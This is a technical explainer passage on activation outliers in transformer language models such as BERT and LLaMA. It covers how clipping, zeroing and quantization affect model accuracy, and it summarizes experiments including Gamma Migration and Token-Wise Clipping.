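# Activation outliers in pretrained transformers and what happens when they are clipped

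## What activation outliers are and what clipping does to them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations, and updates that list layer by layer until it can predict a missing or following token. Most activations in a trained model are small, but a few are extremely large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, the median magnitude is about 0.2 and the largest is 2,622.

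Activation outliers are values far larger than the rest of their tensor (the block of numbers that a layer produces for a whole text). They make it harder to store activations in a few bits. The obvious remedy is clipping, which replaces every value beyond a chosen threshold with the threshold itself. Some outliers can be clipped to a small fraction of their size without reducing accuracy, but clipping far fewer values can also make the model useless. The effect depends largely on where in the network a large value occurs and what the next operation does with it.

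### One token's path through a layer

The model first looks the token up in a table and gets a vector with $d$ coordinates. BERT-base, the smaller version of Google's 2018 model for text classification and similar tasks, has $d = 768$, and LLaMA-2-7B has $d = 4{,}096$. This vector is the start of the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a feed-forward network, and each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it.

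The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector with three learned matrices. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all the tokens that this token may look at, scales the scores, and passes them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

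$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V$$

An attention head's weights are positive and add up to 1, and its output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Many heads run in parallel. Because the total is fixed, any weight not used for relevant tokens must still be assigned to some token. In many models it goes to an attention sink, usually the first token.

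The feed-forward network works on each token alone. In BERT it multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and shrinks the result back to $d$ coordinates with a second matrix. LLaMA and most later models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which expands the vector twice in parallel, multiplies the two expanded copies number by number, and then shrinks the product:

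$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so two factors of 30 give a product of about 900. Very large values can therefore easily arise in the input to $W_{\text{down}}$.

Around both blocks sits a normalization layer, which keeps the numbers at a workable size. BERT uses LayerNorm, which Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write as

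$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ coordinates of one token, $\gamma_i$ is the learned gain for coordinate $i$, and $\beta_i$ is a learned offset. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, a cheaper variant that Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It leaves out the mean:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)},\qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}$$

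In both formulas all the coordinates of a token share one divisor, and the divisor depends on squares, so a single huge coordinate can set it almost alone. The 2,622 in LLaMA-2-7B makes the root mean square at least $2622/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 41, so an ordinary 0.2 in the same vector becomes 0.005 or less. The outlier shrinks too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) proves that after this division, and before the gain, no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for LLaMA-2-7B. The next block therefore receives a vector with a few moderate numbers and the rest close to zero. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models use outliers to rescale everything else in this way.

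BERT and LLaMA also apply normalization in different places. BERT uses the original "post-norm" design, which normalizes the residual stream after each addition. LLaMA uses "pre-norm", in which each block normalizes a copy of its input and leaves the residual stream itself unnormalized.

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \text{Norm}(x + F(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$$

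*Peri-LN* (2025) compares the possible placements of normalization and reports that the size of the activations stays mostly constant from layer to layer in a post-norm model but can grow exponentially with depth in a pre-norm one. In BERT, the stream passes through a normalization layer twice per layer, and the gain is often the reason a coordinate is still huge afterwards. *Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found unusually large gains at the same coordinates where the LayerNorm output had outliers. In LLaMA, the stream itself isn't normalized until the end of the network, so a large number that one block adds stays there until a later block adds a similar number with the opposite sign.

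The same activation value can therefore enter the next matrix multiplication at different sizes in the two designs. A −60 in a BERT LayerNorm output enters it as −60, but LLaMA normalizes its residual stream first, so the 2,622 there is much smaller when it reaches a weight matrix.

### Where the outliers sit

Researchers use the word "outlier" for at least three things, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the others.

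An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is abnormally large on most tokens. The usual numerical test comes from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022). *LLM.int8()*, their paper on running large models in 8-bit arithmetic, counts a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reaches at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and on at least 6% of the token positions. The team chose 6 because perplexity stopped getting worse when they kept every coordinate with a value that large in 16-bit precision and compressed the rest. They set the two percentages so that only one coordinate would qualify in their smallest model, which had 125 million parameters and where the next candidate appeared in a single layer. The 6% threshold is a minimum, so a coordinate can pass the test without being large on most tokens, but in models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, the outliers appeared in every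 layer and on about 75% of token positions.

A massive activation is a single number at one token and one coordinate. Sun and colleagues, who coined the term in 2024, require a magnitude above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median of the same layer output, a definition they call loose. In LLaMA-2-7B, the four largest values are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They do not count the fifth, 157, which is above 100 but only roughly 800 times the median. The gap is clearer in LLaMA-2-13B, where the two largest values are 1,264 and 781 and the next is 51. The positions of massive activations hardly vary. In the 7B model, a short sentence produces some 40,000 activations, and the massive ones are at coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

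In LLaMA-2, outlier dimensions and massive activations occur in different coordinates. The same team applied a version of the test from *LLM.int8()* to the 7B and 13B models and found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B and 25 in the 13B, none of which had massive activations. The two can also occur in the same coordinate. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also persistently large on most other tokens. A model can also have outlier dimensions without massive activations. In the related model Qwen3-Next, whose attention blocks have an additional gate, no value in the stream exceeds 38.5, but coordinate 1572 still stands out on every token.

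The last place outliers appear is inside the feed-forward network, at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$, the matrix that shrinks the vector back down. In *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) measured the inputs of all the main weight matrices in LLaMA-2, Mistral, Gemma and other gated models. They found extreme values at this input in a few early and late layers, on a couple of tokens such as the start-of-text token, a line break or an apostrophe. Usually only the first occurrence of such a token had the spike. Models with the older ungated design also had large values in the stream, but only modest ones at these inputs. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that outliers in the layer outputs of LLaMA-2-7B last through the middle of the network, while those inside the feed-forward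 network appear only near its two ends. The search for outlier dimensions in *LLM.int8()* excluded this input, so that paper's coordinate counts don't include these spikes.

Other papers use different thresholds. An and colleagues set theirs at 1,000 times the mean magnitude, which is stricter than a test based on the median because the outliers pull the mean up. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) counts BERT values as outliers if they are more than six standard deviations from the mean of their tensor. A value of −60 in BERT does not meet the test for massive activations.

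### Clipping, zeroing and mean replacement

Three operations recur in the experiments. Clipping at a threshold $c$ replaces $x$ with $\max(-c, \min(x, c))$, which moves values outside $[-c, c]$ to the nearest endpoint and leaves the rest unchanged. Zeroing sets chosen values to 0. Mean replacement sets each chosen value to its average over many inputs.

Suppose a token has the values (1, −2, 2, 60), and the last coordinate averages 58 over many texts. The table shows the result of applying each operation to this vector, followed by RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1.

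| Operation | Vector | Root mean square | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2, 2, 60) | 30.0 | (0.03, −0.07, 0.07, 2.00) |
| Clipping at 10 | (1, −2, 2, 10) | 5.2 | (0.19, −0.38, 0.38, 1.92) |
| Zeroing the last coordinate | (1, −2, 2, 0) | 1.5 | (0.67, −1.33, 1.33, 0) |
| Mean replacement of the last coordinate | (1, −2, 2, 58) | 29.0 | (0.03, −0.07, 0.07, 2.00) |

Clipping removes five sixths of the outlier, but after normalization the outlier is almost unchanged and the ordinary coordinates are almost six times as large as before. Zeroing the outlier makes them twenty times as large as they were originally. Zeroing one coordinate in the residual stream of a pre-norm model therefore changes every coordinate that the next block receives, so we cannot attribute the damage to the missing value alone. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, so the exact factors differ, but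 the ordinary coordinates still grow whenever the outlier dominates the divisor.

A second problem with zeroing is that a drop in accuracy doesn't prove the model needed the original value, because the later layers also react to the zero that replaced it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how to locate the parts of a model that perform a task, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) split the damage into deletion, in which the model loses information about the input, and what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the later layers or puts them in a state that never came up in training.

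They also measured the size of this effect in GPT-2-small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They replaced one component at a time with whichever constant did the least harm. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zeroing caused and 33.0% of the loss that mean replacement caused. The best constant carries no information about the input either, so the rest of the loss, nearly nine tenths in the case of zeroing, must be spoofing. The components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, tested on one narrow task, and the share for a single outlier coordinate could be quite different. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a collapse after zeroing as a direct measure of importance.

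Mean replacement is a gentler and narrower test. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, it deletes what varies across inputs and preserves what is constant. It therefore barely changes an activation that is nearly the same on every text, as the last row of the table shows. If accuracy holds up, the model does not depend on the variation in that value, but it may still depend heavily on the value being present. The test is most useful together with zeroing. If accuracy holds up when a value is replaced with its mean but drops when it is set to zero, the value is acting like a constant that later layers depend on.

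Clipping differs from both because a clipped value still depends on the input. In Li and Janson's terms, it is a partial ablation. Clipping at 10 leaves a 5 unchanged but turns 12, 60 and 900 all into 10, which removes the excess and the differences among the large values. If this does no harm, the model does not need values above 10 at that point, though it may still need the 10. If it does harm, the test does not show whether the cause is the lost differences or a changed divisor. Clipping also usually applies to a whole tensor, so a low threshold affects many coordinates at once, whereas researchers running zeroing experiments tend to pick a few by hand.

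The location of an intervention matters as much as its type. In a pre-norm model, a change to the residual stream reaches every later layer, whereas a change to the input of one matrix affects that matrix directly and the rest of the model only through its output. Papers also use terms such as "clipping" loosely. For example, Qiu and colleagues write in their introduction that clipping outliers severely degrades models, but they cite the 2024 work on massive activations, which set the outliers to zero.

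### Why engineers clip

The practical motive is quantization. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the cost of matrix multiplication by a factor of about 16, according to Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. The standard method spreads these evenly over a chosen range, with a step size $s$ between neighbours, and stores each activation as the nearest grid point:

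$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{x}{s}\right\rceil + z;\; 0,\; 2^b-1\right),\qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits, the brackets round to the nearest integer, $z$ is the integer that represents zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed value. The clamp function does the clipping, so every quantizer of this type clips, and the only choice is where to set the limits of the range. A value inside the range has a rounding error of at most half a step. Clipping moves a value outside the range to the nearest limit, so its clipping error is its distance from that limit.

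Wei and colleagues found LayerNorm outputs in BERT that range from roughly −60 to 0, so 60 is a realistic magnitude for an outlier. If a quantizer with 256 grid points covers −60 to 60, it has 255 steps, each $120/255 \approx 0.47$ wide. An activation of 0.2 is less than half a step from zero, so the quantizer stores it as 0. If most of the tensor consists of values like that, covering a few outliers means rounding most of the tensor to zero. With a range of −10 to 10, the step shrinks to $20/255 \approx 0.08$, and 0.2 is stored as about 0.24, but 15 and 60 are both clipped to 10.

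A separate step size for each coordinate would avoid the dilemma, but it would be slower. Bondarenko and colleagues explain that when the whole tensor shares one step size, the hardware can do all the additions in a matrix multiplication in fast integer arithmetic and rescale at the end, but when each coordinate has its own, it has to rescale along the way. Dettmers and colleagues instead kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits, which requires two multiplications rather than one.

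Yang and colleagues showed that the rounding error does real harm by quantizing the inputs of only four weight matrices at a time and leaving all other activations unquantized. They ranked the inputs by how large one token's activations were relative to the other tokens'. Quantizing the top four inputs raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B from 7.37 to 11.77 and that of Mistral-7B from 8.35 to 69.45. Quantizing four from the middle of the ranking gave perplexities of 7.38 and 8.35.

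A common way to choose how far to narrow the range is to minimize the average squared error between the original and the quantized tensor. For values inside the range, this error is about $s^2/12$ under the usual approximation, which *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a recent paper on clipping in large language models, also uses. Going from ±60 to ±10 makes the step six times smaller and this error 36 times smaller. But that reduces the error by only about 0.018 per value, while clipping a single 60 to 10 adds $50^2 = 2{,}500$. It takes about 139,000 ordinary values to offset one such outlier. A 128-token text in BERT-base has 98,304 activations per layer output, so by this measure ±10 would be worse than ±60 even if the tensor held just one such outlier.

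The calculation gives a unit of error in the outlier the same weight as a unit of error anywhere else, but the two may not be equally harmful. If the later layers don't use the part of the outlier above 10, the error of 2,500 does no harm and the engineer should clip hard. If they depend on the full 60, even mild clipping may be too much. Wei and colleagues therefore chose the clipping range by its effect on the model's final output instead of the error within the tensor.

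## Clipping BERT, RoBERTa and BART at successive thresholds

Wei and colleagues judged clipping ranges by the final output because of an earlier experiment. They clipped one kind of output in fine-tuned, full-precision models at lower and lower thresholds, measuring accuracy each time. They quantized nothing, so any loss in accuracy came from the clipping.

The team tested BERT, RoBERTa (Facebook's more heavily trained version of BERT) and BART, Facebook's encoder-decoder model, in which one stack of layers reads text and a second generates it. They scored the models on tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests, using each task's development set, which holds examples kept out of training. They clipped either the output of the LayerNorm after attention or the output of GELU inside the feed-forward network, the two kinds of output that 6-bit quantization degraded most.

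The team applied each threshold to all layers at once, so there is one accuracy figure per threshold and none for individual layers. It also recorded the share of tokens that clipping affected in each layer.

### Clipping the LayerNorm after attention

In QNLI, the model has to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A model that always gives the same reply scores about 50%. The outliers in BERT's LayerNorm output are negative, so the thresholds are too. The columns on the right show the percentage of tokens clipped in seven of the twelve layers, which the paper numbers from 0 to 11.

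| Threshold | Accuracy | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.84 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| −60 | 91.67 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| −55 | 91.69 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| −50 | 91.43 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| −45 | 91.25 | 9.9 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
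| −40 | 90.28 | 17.0 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| −35 | 85.54 | 22.5 | 29.4 | 23.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| −30 | 78.36 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 32.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| −25 | 72.73 | 34.8 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| −20 | 72.52 | 41.7 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 34.0 | 6.6 | 19.1 | 40.5 |

The development set has 5,463 questions. Clipping at −45 reduces the number answered correctly by about 32, clipping at −40 by 85, and clipping at −35 by 344. Accuracy changes little as the threshold moves from −60 to −45, then falls by nearly 13 points between −45 and −30.

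The largest values are in the middle layers. At a threshold of −60, clipping affects 3.92% of tokens in each of layers 3 to 8 and none in layers 9 to 11. In layer 6, the share stays at 3.92% from −60 to −25, so there is a wide gap between a few extreme tokens and all the others. A share of 3.92% is two tokens in 51, and the 1.96% that appears in layers 0 and 2 is one in 51. If the average input is 51 tokens long, clipping affects two tokens per input in the middle layers. BERT's input for a pair of texts contains two separator tokens, and Wei and colleagues' plots show extreme values on the separator. The two separators are therefore the most likely candidates, though the paper doesn't make this connection.

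In the first three layers, by contrast, values are spread more evenly, and each lower threshold affects more tokens. Between −40 and −35, where accuracy first drops sharply, the share of affected tokens rises from 13.6% to 23.4% in layer 2 and by about 6 points in layers 0 and 1, while no other layer changes by more than 2 points. This suggests, but does not establish, that the outliers that matter are in the early layers.

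But this is only a correlation, and the same table gives reasons to doubt that it is causal. Between −60 and −45, the share in layer 1 rises from 2.7% to 16.2%, yet accuracy drops by less than half a point. Between −25 and −20, the share in layer 11 triples and accuracy barely changes. The shares also don't show how much clipping changes each value. A token counts once whether its value goes from −36 to −35 or from −60 to −35, so the accuracy loss at −35 could come from the two extreme tokens in the middle layers, which are clipped further at every step without adding to the count. Clipping layers 0 to 2 alone and then the other nine alone would separate these explanations, but Wei and colleagues did not report such a test.

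Clipping may also do some of its damage through the next LayerNorm. In BERT, the clipped vector goes both into the feed-forward network and along the residual stream to that LayerNorm. In a token's vector of 768 coordinates, a single value of −60 adds about $60^2/768 \approx 4.7$ to the mean square, whereas −20 adds about 0.5. Unless the feed-forward network compensates, clipping reduces the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, which makes the ordinary coordinates larger.

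Some of the outlier seems necessary. Clipping it at −45 does little harm, but *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that the language model degrades badly when the gain and offset of the outlier dimensions are set to zero.

### Clipping after GELU

GELU outputs tolerate far harsher clipping. GELU never returns a value below about −0.17, so only the upper limit matters. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

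| Threshold | Accuracy | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.75 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 80 | 87.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| 60 | 87.25 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 87.01 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 87.01 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 87.25 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
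| 5 | 87.25 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 34.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 84.07 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 75.6 | 45.8 | 93.0 |
| 1.5 | 78.92 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 98.0 |

Layers 2, 9 and 10 hold the largest values. Layer 10 has values above 80 on more than 4% of tokens, and layer 2 has values above 40 on 3.8%. In the other nine layers, hardly any values exceed 20. MRPC's development set has only 408 pairs, so the difference between 87.75% and 87.25% accuracy is two pairs, and the small changes between thresholds of 80 and 5 are not meaningful. Accuracy drops more clearly at a threshold of 2, where the model gets 13 more pairs wrong, and at 1.5, where it gets another 21 wrong.

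BART's curve is even flatter on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. CoLA is scored by the Matthews correlation, multiplied here by 100, and guessing scores 0. BART scores 56.32 without clipping and at every threshold from 80 down to 10. It scores 56.58 at a threshold of 5, 54.06 at 2 and 52.37 at 1.5. The large values are nearly all in the decoder. Values in its first two layers exceed 80 on about 8.6% of tokens, while no encoder layer has values above 40. CoLA sentences are short, so 8.6% is probably again one token per input.

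Wei and colleagues plotted a similar sweep for RoBERTa on QNLI. Clipping everything between 10 and 100 down to 10 left accuracy at 91.02, the same as without clipping. Accuracy fell to 90.63 and then 85.93 at the next two thresholds. The paper reports RoBERTa's QNLI accuracy as 92.68 elsewhere, so the sweep probably used a smaller test set. The three scores correspond to 233, 232 and 220 correct answers out of 256, the number of examples the team used to calibrate its quantizers. If the test set was that size, the first drop is one question and the second is twelve more.

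The team concluded from these sweeps that the largest outliers can be clipped because very few tokens have them. In RoBERTa, about 3% of tokens have a value above 10. The final drop, to 85.93, comes when clipping affects 92.9% of tokens. Besides the separator, the tokens with extreme values include the start token, full stops, commas and frequent words such as "the" and "of". These tokens are all very common in the training text and have larger word embeddings than other tokens, so the team suspects that frequency is the cause. They did not test this because it would have required pretraining a model again.

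The MRPC figures suggest that the conclusion is too narrow. At a threshold of 5, clipping affects half of the tokens in layer 0 and nearly half in layer 11, yet BERT classifies as many pairs correctly as it does at 80. So rarity alone can't explain why clipping is harmless. A more general explanation is that how far a GELU output exceeds 5 has little effect on the next matrix's output. The GELU output feeds only that matrix, while the LayerNorm output also continues along the residual stream. That could explain why BERT tolerates a cut from over 80 to 5 in the GELU output but only from about −60 to −45 in the LayerNorm output, although the two sweeps used different tasks.

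The evidence is also limited because each combination of model, task and output appears once, the paper gives no error bars, and only one of the four sweeps concerns LayerNorm.

### The gain as an amplifier

The team attributes the outliers to particular coordinates as well as particular tokens. In BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, the LayerNorm output is abnormally large at coordinates 308 and 381 on nearly all tokens. The learned gain $\gamma$ is also unusually large at 308, and because every token shares the same gain, this enlarges that coordinate in every token's vector.

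To see how much of the outlier comes from the gain, Wei and colleagues divided it out of the formula for LayerNorm:

$$X'_{t,j} = \frac{X_{t,j}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j},\qquad \widetilde{X}_{t,j} = \gamma_j\,X'_{t,j}$$

Here $t$ is the token, $j$ the coordinate, $\widetilde{X}$ the ordinary LayerNorm output and $X'$ the output without the gain. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $X'$ still has outliers, but weaker ones. The team then quantized both versions to 6 bits and compared each with its unquantized original by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. Across the twelve layers, the similarity ranged from 93.3% to 98.6% for $\widetilde{X}$ and was at least 98.7% for $X'$.

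Removing the gain improved the similarity by up to 5.8 points in BERT, by more than 20 points at two of the LayerNorms in a BART model for summarizing news, and by at most about 1.6 points in RoBERTa. The gain is therefore a major amplifier of outliers in BERT and BART and a minor one in RoBERTa, but it is not their only source in any of the three models.

The normalization layer's gain also amplifies outliers in decoder models. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) splits the layer into its two steps and counts the outlier dimensions after each. It counts a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its average is far above the tensor's average and its values vary little. Dividing by the vector's overall size created no new outlier dimensions, but multiplying by the gain did.

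Wei and colleagues tried penalizing large or uneven gains during fine-tuning, but they could not suppress the extreme ones without hurting accuracy. Raman and colleagues ran a more direct test on LLaMA-3.2-3B. They replaced every gain beyond a certain number of standard deviations with the mean and, as a control, replaced the same number of randomly chosen gains. They varied the threshold, as in the clipping experiments, but changed weights instead of clipping activations. The figures are perplexities on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

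| Gains replaced | Beyond 6 SD | Beyond 4 SD | Beyond 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying gains | 8.35 | 11.42 | 61.95 |
| Random gains, same number | 7.83 | 7.91 | 8.04 |

The unmodified model scores 7.83. Replacing random gains barely hurts the model at any threshold, but replacing the outlying gains ruins it at the lowest threshold. The model evidently depends on its outlying gains, so a quantization method has to preserve their effect.

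### Gamma Migration

Wei and colleagues' first technique, Gamma Migration, does this by moving the multiplication by $\gamma$ to a point after quantization. It has four steps:

1. Replace each LayerNorm with the version that outputs $X'$.
2. Quantize $X'$, whose range is narrower than that of $\widetilde{X}$.
3. Multiply column $j$ of the next weight matrix by $\gamma_j$, once and in advance.
4. On the residual branch, which bypasses that matrix, multiply the vector by $\gamma$ after converting it back from integers.

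The third step works because a matrix multiplication is a sum over coordinates, and it makes no difference whether the gain belongs to the activation or to the weight:

$$h_i=\sum_j W_{i,j}\,(\gamma_j X'_{t,j})=\sum_j (W_{i,j}\,\gamma_j)\,X'_{t,j}$$

In full precision, the modified model computes exactly the same function as before, with no clipping. The change helps only when the quantizer rounds. Suppose one coordinate is −15 before a gain of 4, and all the others lie between −3 and 3 with gains of 1. A 6-bit quantizer has 63 steps. Each step is 1.0 wide when the quantizer covers the range after the gain (−60 to 3), but only 0.29 wide when it covers the range before the gain (−15 to 3).

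On SST-2, moving the outlying gains into the weight matrix hardly made the matrix harder to quantize, though in principle it could have. The cosine similarity between the 6-bit and original weights was 99.95% in every layer before the change and at least 99.90% after it. The change also adds almost no computation, since the multiplication on the residual branch replaces the one inside LayerNorm.

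### Token-Wise Clipping

The second technique chooses the clipping range. For a candidate step size $s$, the team runs the quantized model and measures how far its final output $\hat f(s)$ is from the output $f$ of the original model:

$$L(s)=\lVert \hat f(s)-f\rVert_F^2$$

Trying many ranges in this way takes a long time if most of them fall in the region where clipping makes no difference. The sweeps suggested a shortcut, since the values in that region belong to a few tokens. The search has a coarse stage and a fine one:

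1. For every token, take its largest value, which gives a list $o^u$ with one number per token. Make a second list $o^l$ of the smallest values.
2. Pick a ratio $\alpha$ and set the upper limit $c^u$ to the $\alpha$-quantile of $o^u$. At $\alpha = 0.97$, for example, 97% of tokens have no value above the limit. Set the lower limit $c^l$ from the other list in the same way.
3. Compute the step size $s=(c^u-c^l)/(2^b-1)$, where $b$ is the number of bits, and then $L(s)$.
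4. Repeat for a grid of ratios and keep the step size with the smallest loss.
5. Starting from there, adjust $s$ by gradient descent on the same loss.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens with 768 values each, and three of the tokens each contain one huge value. These three values are 0.004% of the tensor, so a search over percentiles of all the values must take tiny steps at the extreme end of the distribution. But they are 3 of the 100 token maxima, so a ratio of 0.97 excludes all of them at once.

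With 256 calibration examples, trying 30 ratios took 136 seconds. A grid search that tried as many values to minimize squared error within each tensor took 1,754 seconds and gave worse ranges. For RoBERTa's GELU output on QNLI, the grid search gave a threshold of 40 because of the weakness of the squared-error criterion described earlier, although the sweep had shown that the output can be clipped at 10 without losing accuracy.

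The table shows what the two techniques add with RoBERTa's weights, embeddings and activations quantized to 6 bits. The baseline covers the full range of each tensor, so it clips nothing.

| RoBERTa | QNLI | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 92.68 | 90.44 | 62.50 |
| 6 bits, full range | 62.13 | 67.40 | 0.00 |
| with Gamma Migration | 78.56 | 82.84 | 0.00 |
| with Token-Wise Clipping | 79.66 | 79.90 | 37.64 |
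| with both | 86.82 | 83.33 | 46.35 |

Each technique recovers a lot on QNLI and MRPC, and the combination is best on all three tasks. On CoLA, Gamma Migration alone recovers nothing. The final gradient step contributes little, adding 0.2 points on QNLI and losing almost 2 on RTE, a small task on whether one sentence follows from another. For BERT, both techniques together gave a 6-bit average of 81.19 over eight GLUE tasks, compared with 74.49 for the best earlier method and 83.83 in full precision. The abstract's claim that this reaches the full-precision level is generous, since a gap of 2.6 points remains. At 8 bits the average was 83.96, slightly above full precision.

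### Later sweeps on decoder models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and two of the three, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders that don't generate text. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest later experiments on models that do, in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*. They used LLaMA and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, in sizes from 560 million to 13 billion parameters. They clipped values above $\mu+k\sigma$ for $k$ = 10, 5 and 3, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the tensor.

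The results were much worse than Wei and colleagues'. Even at $k=3$, where clipping affected fewer than 0.1% of values on average, the models' performance degraded severely, and LLaMA suffered more than BLOOM. The paper shows this only as curves of perplexity and accuracy in predicting a passage's last word, with no breakdown by layer. The models tolerated other errors in large values well. When the team added noise of a fixed total strength, the models did best if the noise was proportional to each value, and almost stopped working if the smallest values received the most. Clipping, however, changes large values by more than the models can tolerate.

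Several differences could explain the contrast with BERT. Wei and colleagues clipped only one kind of output, whereas Gong and colleagues mention no such restriction, and their noise experiments changed weights as well as activations. LLaMA models also have massive activations, which would be among the first values clipped. A threshold of three standard deviations clips them even when they make up far less than 0.1% of the tensor.

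Clipping isn't always harmful in decoder models. In *SASQ*, Mao, Chen and Kang (2025) froze the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and trained only the quantizer's scale factors, which determine where it clips. With factors computed in the usual way from sample texts and then held fixed, perplexity was above 400. With trained factors, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 4.7% lower than the original 16-bit model's. Mao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping some outliers. But they trained the factors on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, so part of the gain may come from adaptation to that kind of text. Because the thresholds were learned, the result also doesn't show how accuracy varies with the threshold.

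More recent work on quantization mostly removes the outliers by other means before clipping. *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix, which spreads a large coordinate over many others, and compensates for this in the weights. When *QuaRot* then varies the clipping range for the stored keys and values in LLaMA-2-7B, with the rest of the model in full precision, perplexity stays between 5.510 and 5.532. The experiments in *IMC-CLINIC* apply the same rotation before setting any clipping thresholds. These sweeps are flat because little is left to clip, so they do not test whether the model needed the original outliers.

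A flat perplexity curve also does not prove that a model is unharmed. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares quantizers on small decoder models. With the clipping range tuned for perplexity, perplexity rose by 6–16% on three models, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell by 10–17%. Clipping was still better than not clipping. On Llama-3.2-3B, extending the range to the largest value nearly doubled the loss in TriviaQA accuracy, from 5.9 to 11.6 points.

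No published study appears to clip one layer of a decoder language model at a time and measure accuracy, which would show where large values matter. *INSIDE* (2024) clips only the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B, at a single setting (the most extreme 0.2% at either end), to detect made-up answers. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) uses "clipping" to mean setting coordinates to zero. It zeroes different coordinates in different layers of BERT-large, such as coordinate 896 in the first ten layers.

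## Quantizing BERT and finding the outputs that cannot be compressed

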